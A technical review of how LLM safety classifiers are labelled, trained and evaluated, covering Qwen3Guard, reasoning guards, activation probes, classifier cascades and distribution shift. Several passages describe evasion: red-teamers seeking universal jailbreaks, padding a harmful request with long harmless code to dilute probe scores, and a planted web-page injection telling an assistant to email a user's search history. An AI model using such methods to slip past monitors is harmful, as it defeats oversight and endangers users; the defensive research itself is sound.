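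*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that both statistics can be low when one label dominates, even if the annotators nearly always agree. With the same 78 disagreements but equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels, alpha would be about 0.85. It is therefore best to report the raw agreement as well.

The statistics also depend on how difficult the examples are. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on the Bluesky posts, but a quarter of those posts came from verified organisations, and all of that quarter were safe. When two of the researchers judged which of two models had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. *Paved with True Intents* reports 0.55 for prompts that a strong guard had misclassified. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf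 Large Language Models* (2025), three researchers reached an alpha of 0.95 when rating 1,000 responses. They had discussed the definitions and chosen examples together beforehand, so people outside the team might agree less.

This disagreement limits what a test can show about a classifier. If the first person's labels on Mishra and colleagues' pairs were the answer key, the second person would score an F1 of only 0.70 on harmful responses. A difference of a few F1 points between two guards on data like this could easily come from the choice of annotator.

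### How Qwen labelled 1.19 million samples

Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. To cover every category in the safety policy, Qwen gave language models seed prompts and keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives, and had them write more prompts. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Chat models with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so Qwen obtained those from base models, which lack that training.

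Several Qwen models then voted on a label for each unlabelled sample. The resulting labels had an F1 above 0.9 when measured against a small set of human labels.

The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Few samples had this label, so Qwen added more by using disagreements between models. It split the data in half and trained two guard models on the first half, one with extra safe samples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Both models then labelled the second half, and Qwen marked the samples they disagreed on as controversial. It swapped the halves and repeated the process. Finally, it used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct remaining labelling errors.

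Qwen's report contradicts itself on which of the two guards is stricter. It first explains that a larger share of safe samples makes a guard more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. It then names the guard trained with extra safe samples "Strict" and describes it as tending to predict "unsafe". The first statement is consistent with how training works, since going from equal numbers to two safe samples for each unsafe one lowers a calibrated classifier's logit for "unsafe" by ln 2, or 0.69. A prompt with a 0.6 probability of harm then drops to 0.43 and passes at a threshold of 0.5. The two names are probably swapped, but this would not change the controversial labels, which depend only on whether the guards' predictions differ.

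The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 scores on English prompts, with "controversial" counted as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
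| Mean | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Treating "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe raises the same model's score by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. Qwen attributes such differences to the benchmarks' policies, since Aegis is stricter about borderline prompts than ToxicChat or OpenAI's dataset. A smaller version trained without the "controversial" label scored between the two settings on both ToxicChat and Aegis, so the extra label helps an operator match a particular policy.

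Qwen publishes an average of 90.0 for the 8B model by taking the better mode for each benchmark. A developer using one mode for all seven benchmarks would get 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing guard with only one mode. The choice matters less on English responses, where the model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the best competitor's 79.9.

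### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A guard with a fixed taxonomy learns its policy from examples that annotators labelled under it. If the policy changes, the developer needs to collect new labels and retrain the guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that instead receive a written policy along with the content and reason about it before giving a verdict. If the pharmacy wanted to flag questions about dangerous doses, it could rewrite one rule without retraining the model.

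OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing quickly, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. It acknowledges that fixed classifiers are faster and use less compute, and that they can still be more accurate when trained on tens of thousands of good labels. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to review. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. *LPG* (2026) found that guards which write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower.

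Following a supplied policy is also difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to label each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did this for 46.3% of items. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which models had to list exactly which rules each of 1,000 conversations broke.

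| Policy supplied | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 35.3% |
| About 33 rules, rewritten around invented concepts | 0.2% | 12.9% |

A conversation broke about six rules on average, and a single error made the whole answer wrong, so these figures understate how often the models were right about individual rules. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so much of the difficulty is in finding and combining rules. Berlin and Swanda's results support this, since even the 20-billion-parameter version labelled most material about as consistently as much larger models when it read the document for a single category.

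Nandwana and colleagues argue for run-time policies because one fixed standard cannot suit every audience. Content about dating may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for children. They trained their guard, Roblox Guard 1.0, on 384,000 examples that kept the categories of their original datasets, to teach it to follow different taxonomies. It reached an F1 of 79.6% on Roblox's own benchmark, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. However, its training data included synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a policy document covering all the safety categories. Without the synthetic data, its F1 fell to 20.3%, which suggests that it had learned Roblox's policy mainly from examples. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the guard could apply an unfamiliar policy supplied at run time.

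Majumdar and colleagues tested guards on a policy from outside their training. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of them unsafe, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was based on reached 0.44. Mistral's Shieldstral, which is designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the posts. Public posts with images differ from chatbot conversations, so both guards may do better on the material they were built for. For general-purpose models, adding specific rules to the category definitions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

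This kind of over-flagging is a particular risk for guards that have learned to recognise harm in general. *SingGuard* (2026) concludes that a guard must also learn when a risk falls outside the current policy. Its training method raised accuracy in following changing policies from 65% to 74%.

### Human and machine labels

Language models can label far more text than people can, and often more consistently. Berlin and Swanda gave the same detailed documents to three people and three language models. On non-violent crime, the people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. Some of the people had filed conversations under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without checking whether non-violent crime also applied. The gap was small for harassment, where the people disagreed on 43 and the models on 38.

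Consistent labels can be wrong. Berlin and Swanda revise each document where models disagree, which favours agreement, although they ran this comparison on data they had not used for revisions. Models also still disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from the safety dataset BeaverTails. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and other pairs of automated judges had 0.47 or 0.48.

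Comparisons of machine labels with human judgments also give mixed results. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between GPT-4o and human annotators on harmful instructions, but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each machine label in a sample. For responses, individual people agreed with the label 72.6% of the time and the majority agreed 82.7% of the time, so some of the apparent machine errors were probably disagreements among the people.

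A vote among models can correct one model's error, but not an error they all share. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* found that automated judges systematically fail to distinguish discussing a risk from recommending it. A guard trained on their labels could learn to flag a pharmacist's warning about overdoses. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies because models from the same family tend to share biases. The models that voted on Qwen's labels were all Qwen models, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. *DT-Guard* (2026) compares each machine label with the dataset's original label, then uses repeated votes and expert review.

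When harmful messages are rare, most of a labelling model's "harmful" labels can be wrong too. In Roblox's tests, GPT-4o caught 90.4% of the violations that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the non-violating examples. If 1% of messages were harmful, roughly nine in ten of its "harmful" labels would be wrong, and a classifier trained on them would learn to repeat many of those mistakes.

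Developers can avoid part of this problem by deciding the label before they generate the text. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in areas such as finance, law and education. Language models then wrote examples that broke a given rule and rewrote them into harmless versions on the same topic. These harmless versions are hard negatives, meaning that they closely resemble harmful examples, and they are more demanding than harmless examples on unrelated topics. But each label records what the model was asked to write, so it will be wrong if the model wrote something else.

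Kang and colleagues compared 19 guards on the resulting dataset of over 100,000 examples. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62.1 on messaging platforms' rules and 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. The second score may be low mainly because Llama Guard 4's own policy doesn't cover those rules.

Merging existing datasets brings in the errors and policies of each one. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, combined 13 datasets into GuardEval, which has more than 130,000 prompts and 106 subcategories. One of their published examples, instructions for making a shotgun out of metal pipe, has the category "Sexual". They labelled an item unsafe if any source dataset did, but settled conflicting or ambiguous items by a two-out-of-three vote between the original label, OpenAI's moderation service and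 Llama Guard. These rules give opposite results when the original label is unsafe but OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both rate the item safe.

Machlovi and colleagues also evaluate the two voting moderators on GuardEval, so these systems are partly scored against their own verdicts. The effect is probably small, since most labels came directly from the source datasets and the two still scored only 0.64 and 0.61. Machlovi and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1 of 0.832 for their own guard, which they trained on GuardEval. However, their detailed results give a macro average of 0.776 on prompts and 0.828 for the unsafe class alone, so the size of the guard's lead is unclear.

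## Training safety classifiers

Once a developer has labelled examples, they have to choose what kind of model to train on them. The choice affects how long each check takes and whether the check can run while the assistant is still writing.

### Guards that write a verdict

To make a guard that writes its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does, a developer continues the training of an existing language model. The loss is cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the verdict:

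L = −Σ ln P(v_j | input, v_1, …, v_{j−1}),

where v_j is the j-th token. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 and then gives the correct category 0.5. The loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92, so three quarters of it comes from the category, even if the operator only cares about the verdict.

The early Llama Guards improved little from one version to the next. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, report average F1 scores on harmful prompts of 64.9, 63.6 and 68.5 for the first three, weighting each benchmark by its size. Qwen compared later guards with a plain average over seven benchmarks:

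| Guard | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 |

Llama Guard 4 is larger and newer than Llama Guard 3 but scores lower on both tasks. The smallest Qwen3Guard model scores within two points of a version 13 times its size. Training data and how closely the policies match seem to matter more here than parameter count.

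A guard model's speed depends heavily on how many tokens it generates, because each token requires another pass through the model. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but generates only a single "Yes" or "No", took 85 milliseconds on a short input. That was a fifth of the time taken by Qwen3Guard-8B, which generates a category as well as a verdict.

### Small encoders

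An encoder avoids this delay by scoring every label in one pass. GLiGuard's input begins with a list of tasks and their possible labels, each preceded by a marker token, and ends with the message. The encoder processes the list and the message together, so the numbers it produces for each marker depend on both. A small network then turns each marker's numbers into a logit.

If exactly one label can apply, as with safe and unsafe, a softmax turns the logits s_i into probabilities that add up to 1:

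p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

When several labels can apply, as with the 14 harm categories, each logit goes through its own sigmoid. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for all the tasks and a term that discourages overconfidence. During training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels and dropped each one with a probability of 15%, so that the model could not rely on a label's position in the list.

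GLiGuard marks a prompt unsafe if either its safety task or its harm-category task indicates harm. This rule raised F1 from 93.4 with the safety task alone to 97.7 on a set of clearly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Average F1 across the benchmarks rose from 87.0 to 87.7. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule because it had the best average on the same benchmarks they report, so the final average is probably slightly too high.

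A bigger problem is that the comparison with larger guards may mix two metrics. Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their scores as macro-averaged F1, but their figures for WildGuard match ones that Liu, Gao and colleagues report as F1 for the harmful class alone.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) compares eleven guards on the same evaluation. The paper's own family of encoders, also called Opir, uses a taxonomy of 996 labels: 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 specific ones. Language models wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each entry, and a panel of three other models or versions checked whether modified prompts were still unsafe. The table gives macro-averaged F1 over 12 datasets and the median time for an input of 1,024 tokens.

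| Guard | Output | Average F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge (32 million parameters) | Scores | 62.4 | 9 ms |
| GLiGuard | Scores | 69.1 | 29 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | Scores | 80.5 | 26 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Written verdict | 74.6 | 91 ms |
| WildGuard | Written verdict | 76.5 | 243 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8 billion) | Written verdict | 80.6 | 98 ms |

The largest Opir model nearly ties with Nemotron and takes about a quarter of the time. The Opir model's training data included parts of Aegis 2 and WildGuard, which also supply test sets, and this probably helped its scores. GLiGuard does much worse against larger models here than in its developers' comparison.

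The speed advantage of encoders also depends on the software used to run the larger models they are compared with. At 1,024 tokens, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 486 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a ratio of almost seven. Stepanov and Smechov measured a ratio of about three, but they ran the larger guards on vLLM, a program built to serve language models quickly, while Zaratiana and colleagues used a general-purpose library.

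### Guards that reason first

A guard can also write its reasoning before the verdict. To train GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt and response with the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced 460,000 steps for 127,000 examples. They then trained a language model to write both the steps and the verdict, using the same summed cross-entropy as before.

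A second stage of training concentrates on hard examples. The guard answers each example several times, and the developers keep the examples on which it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For each of these they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and minimize

L = −α ln σ(A − B).

A is a scaled logarithm of how much more probable the correct answer has become since the start of this stage, and B is the same quantity for the incorrect answer. Both start at zero. When α is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.31 if A rises to 0.5 and B falls to −0.5. The weight α is larger for examples that the guard usually gets wrong.

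The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner reached a weighted average F1 of 81.1 on prompts, compared with 78.0 for WildGuard. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because GuardReasoner's entire lead comes from ToxicChat, which supplies 41% of the test prompts. GuardReasoner led by eight points on ToxicChat, but its training data included ToxicChat's training set. On WildGuard's test set, GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard 88.9.

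*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found in controlled experiments that guards trained to reason needed only a fraction of the training data to compete with guards that don't reason. Shortening the reasoning, or training one guard that can work with or without it, reduced the delay while preserving performance.

That delay can be long. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) found that a guard called ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per prompt. ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two.

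The paper's own guard, LR-Guard, replaces the written reasoning with 32 special tokens added to the end of the input: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The model processes them in one pass. Its training loss has three parts. The first pulls the model's internal values at these tokens towards ARBITER's values for the corresponding text, and its label probabilities towards ARBITER's. The second rewards the correct verdict, averaging the loss separately over the label, the explanation and the formatting so that the longer parts don't outweigh the label. The third trains an add-on to reconstruct ARBITER's written reasoning from the model's stored values.

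LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds per prompt, 19.4 times faster than ARBITER. Most of that time went on writing a formatted answer that quotes the unsafe phrases, and the bare verdict took only 70 milliseconds. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two guards had similar F1 scores:

| Dataset | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| ToxicChat | 82.3 | 83.7 |

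WildGuard, which doesn't reason, also scores 88.9 on WildGuardMix, so reasoning has no clear advantage there. Islam and colleagues found that the special tokens affect LR-Guard's decisions. Replacing the tokens' internal values with those from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the probability of the correct verdict. The reconstructed explanations warrant more caution, because the add-on learned to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning, which may differ from how LR-Guard reached its verdict.

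### Turning a constitution into training data

Few real conversations involve chemical weapons, so a developer who wants to block requests about them has to create most of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In their chemical example, permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while restricted content includes acquiring restricted chemicals.

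A language model without safety training writes queries for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Other models translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the instructions around them, and generate simulated attacks. Sharma and colleagues then add harmless queries and answers collected from contractors. If the policy changes, a developer can edit the constitution and generate new data.

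In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, detection at a fixed false-positive rate generally improved with a larger classifier, more training data and more kinds of variation. The revised method, which included a longer list of permitted content, also reduced false alarms. Their earlier prototype, whose constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a refusal rate of 44%. When they applied the revised method to the same constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from narrowing the target to chemical weapons.

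### Hard negatives and class ratios

Permitted categories are most useful when they produce hard negatives. Suppose a very simple classifier adds up a weight for each word in a message. Its training data contain a request for a way to overdose and a question about the symptoms of an overdose, and it currently assigns each a 0.7 probability of harm.

The slope for each word's weight is the sum of p − y over the messages that contain it. For "overdose", it is (0.7 − 1) + (0.7 − 0) = 0.4, so training lowers that weight. For words that appear only in the harmful request, the slope is −0.3, so their weights rise. Without the harmless question, the slope for "overdose" would also be −0.3, and the classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of harm.

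Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard wrongly flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about family gatherings as hate. They also judged that many of its apparent errors came from doubtful benchmark labels.

Adding hard negatives and changing the class ratio affect the decision boundary differently. Suppose the training data contain 300 harmful and 100 harmless messages that the classifier cannot tell apart. Its best estimate of the probability that one of them is harmful is 300/400, or 0.75. Adding 300 more harmless messages of this kind (hard negatives) lowers the estimate to 300/700, or 0.43, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 stops flagging them. Its predictions for unrelated messages need not change. Doubling every harmless example instead would lower the estimate only to 0.6 and would also make the classifier more permissive about all other messages.

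Therefore, if the classifier cannot learn what distinguishes hard negatives from harmful requests, adding hard negatives reduces false alarms only by letting more harmful requests through.

Some papers use "hard negatives" in a second sense. Stepanov and Smechov use the term for harmful prompts that existing guards miss, and they train on these as well as on harmless examples that mention sensitive subjects.

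### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Chat assistants usually show an answer as the model writes it. A guard that checks only the complete answer either delays it or lets the user read harmful text before the verdict arrives. Qwen therefore offers a second version of its guard, Stream Qwen3Guard, with a classification head that scores each token as it appears. This version is less accurate than the one that writes a verdict, though Qwen describes the loss as modest.

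The main difficulty is that the training label covers the whole exchange, while the classifier needs a verdict at every token. Suppose two of the pharmacy assistant's answers begin with the same harmless sentence about paracetamol. One continues with the dose from the leaflet and has the label 0. The other goes on to describe a method of overdosing and has the label 1. If the loss compares every token's score with the final label, the average loss on the shared sentence is

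−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The classifier learns to give a perfectly harmless sentence a 50% probability of harm.

Sharma and colleagues handle this by changing which score the loss uses. Early in training, the loss uses each token's own score. It then gradually shifts to the highest score so far in the answer, completing the change three quarters of the way through training. Using the highest score matches how the system works in use, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop an answer. In a harmless answer of 100 tokens, a false alarm at token 10 now adds to the loss at all the later tokens too. In a harmful answer, low scores at the beginning add to the loss only until the score rises. Using the highest score from the start of training can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction.

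The input and output classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant. The system also has to act promptly when a classifier flags text. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. Some harmful exchanges seem harmless when the prompt or the answer is read alone. The new classifier was harder to get past, but it used 50% more compute, partly because a larger model now checked the answers. A probe can score every token with much less compute.

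At token t, the probe computes a logit from the assistant's activations ψ_t:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where training sets the weights W and the constant b. The best version joins together the activations from every layer of the model. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

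Two changes adapt the probe to streaming. The first is to average the logits over the latest M tokens, with M = 16 in the main experiments:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M.

If 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 6, the average logit is −2.44, which gives an 8% probability of harm. The one high-scoring token alone would give 99.8%. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

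The second change is to the loss. Each position's cross-entropy receives a weight from a softmax over the averaged logits:

L = Σ w_t × CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ).

CE is the cross-entropy between the exchange's label y and the predicted probability. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the averaged logits at four positions are −3, −3, −2 and 3.

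| Averaged logit | Weight | Cross-entropy if harmful | Cross-entropy if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | 2.07 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.08 | 3.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe correctly gave the harmless opening low scores and then detected the harm. The plain average penalizes those low scores heavily, but the weighted loss is almost zero. If the exchange is harmless, the final score is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the weighted loss is nearly four times the plain average. Because the weights always add up to 1, a probe that never raises an alarm still has a high loss on harmful exchanges. With logits of −3 throughout, for example, the loss would be 3.05.

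Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of the system, again with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both lowered it most. The probe that used all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless.

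A weighted average of the probe's logit and that classifier's worked better than either alone. Their rankings of exchanges are less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

### A cheap first stage

The final system is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier. The final logit is then

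0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −1.25, a 22% probability of harm. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computation but doesn't necessarily cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low. It has to be low because exchanges that the probe doesn't flag never reach the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in compute between an earlier cascade and the new one. The earlier cascade ran a first classifier on all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. In the new cascade, a probe that uses almost no compute sends on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the figure down to about 0.055.

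| System | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities / red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate input and output classifiers. Some of it comes from newer models and more efficient software, since an updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

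Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a different sample of traffic with different classifiers and a narrower target. In the table, the final system refuses less than the separate classifiers but more than the other two. During its trial, the final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

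Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that worked on all eight target questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. They found one serious vulnerability, which worked on more than five of the questions. The final system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities in the table, but one case is too few to establish an improvement. The exact 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. Experts outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though only with considerable effort.

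### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a short harmful request can be surrounded by a large amount of harmless code.

Surrounding a harmful request with long harmless text defeats a probe that averages over the whole prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 8 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 1.25. With 100,000 harmless tokens, it is about −1, almost the same as without the request. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is that one of its tokens will score high by accident. One probe that used the highest score missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

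As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and takes the highest average. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini models given written instructions to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
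| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Learned weights, whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. False alarms on cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks count less than misses, because Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms of this kind acceptable.

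Training on long prompts fixed the problem without a new design, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts and performed almost as well. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs and found one with an error of 2.53%.

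A probe's design affected its test error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the simple average to the best design lowered it by 3.9.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower error than the selected probe in the full results, although one figure caption describes the probes as better than language models. The probes and the language models are all far from reliable against deliberate attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of prompts from automated red-teaming, and Flash missed 21%.

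Combining the two kinds of classifier gave the best results. In Google's cascade, Flash, rather than a human reviewer, decides the cases that score between two thresholds. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage reviews every high score. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

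## How safety classifiers perform on unfamiliar data

Most of the scores so far come from test data that resembles the training data, often because both came from the same collection. A deployed classifier processes messages from people who wrote neither. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the messages in use "distribution shift", and a random test split contains almost none of it.

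Suppose the pharmacy pays contractors to write harmful requests and takes its harmless examples from real customers. The contractors write carefully, while the customers make spelling mistakes. A classifier could then do well on the training data by treating good spelling as a sign of harm. A random split puts examples from the same contractors and customers in the test set, so the classifier would score well there too, but it would miss a misspelled request for a dangerous dose.

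### Holding out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer starts with K labelled datasets from different sources and then:

1. sets one dataset aside completely;
2. trains the classifier on the other K − 1, using only those to choose the threshold and other settings;
3. scores every item in the dataset that was set aside;
4. repeats this for each dataset in turn, training a new classifier each time;
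5. reports the result for each dataset as well as an overall figure.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, evaluated probes using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data at random, but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table shows accuracy on the six datasets that have their own test sets.

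| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so a gap as small as deepset's means little.

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. A classifier that Fomin trained on the same activations correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. But the gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both classes, so single-class datasets can't fully explain it.

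Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. The remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the directions lowered accuracy the most, probably because they also carry information about harm.

Part of the fall in overall AUROC may come from pooling scores across datasets. Each dataset has its own probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The accuracy figures don't pool scores in this way, but they also fall.

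### Three guards on 13 datasets

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, 2026) tested three open guards on 13 public datasets. The averages below weight each dataset equally. The last column shows results for a separate model that predicts whether the guard's verdict is right.

| Guard | Accuracy | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged | Best accuracy of second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
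| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters) | 58% | 59% | 10% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 68% | 46% | 7% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 69% | 49% | 6% | 82.7% |

Missing half of the unsafe items may be less serious than it sounds, because nine of the 13 datasets are mainly about prompt injection or extracting hidden information such as a password. A typical injection is a sentence planted in a web page that tells the assistant to email the user's search history to a stranger. The sentence contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful, and it would be a legitimate request if the user had typed it, so a guard that enforces a content policy may be right to let it pass.

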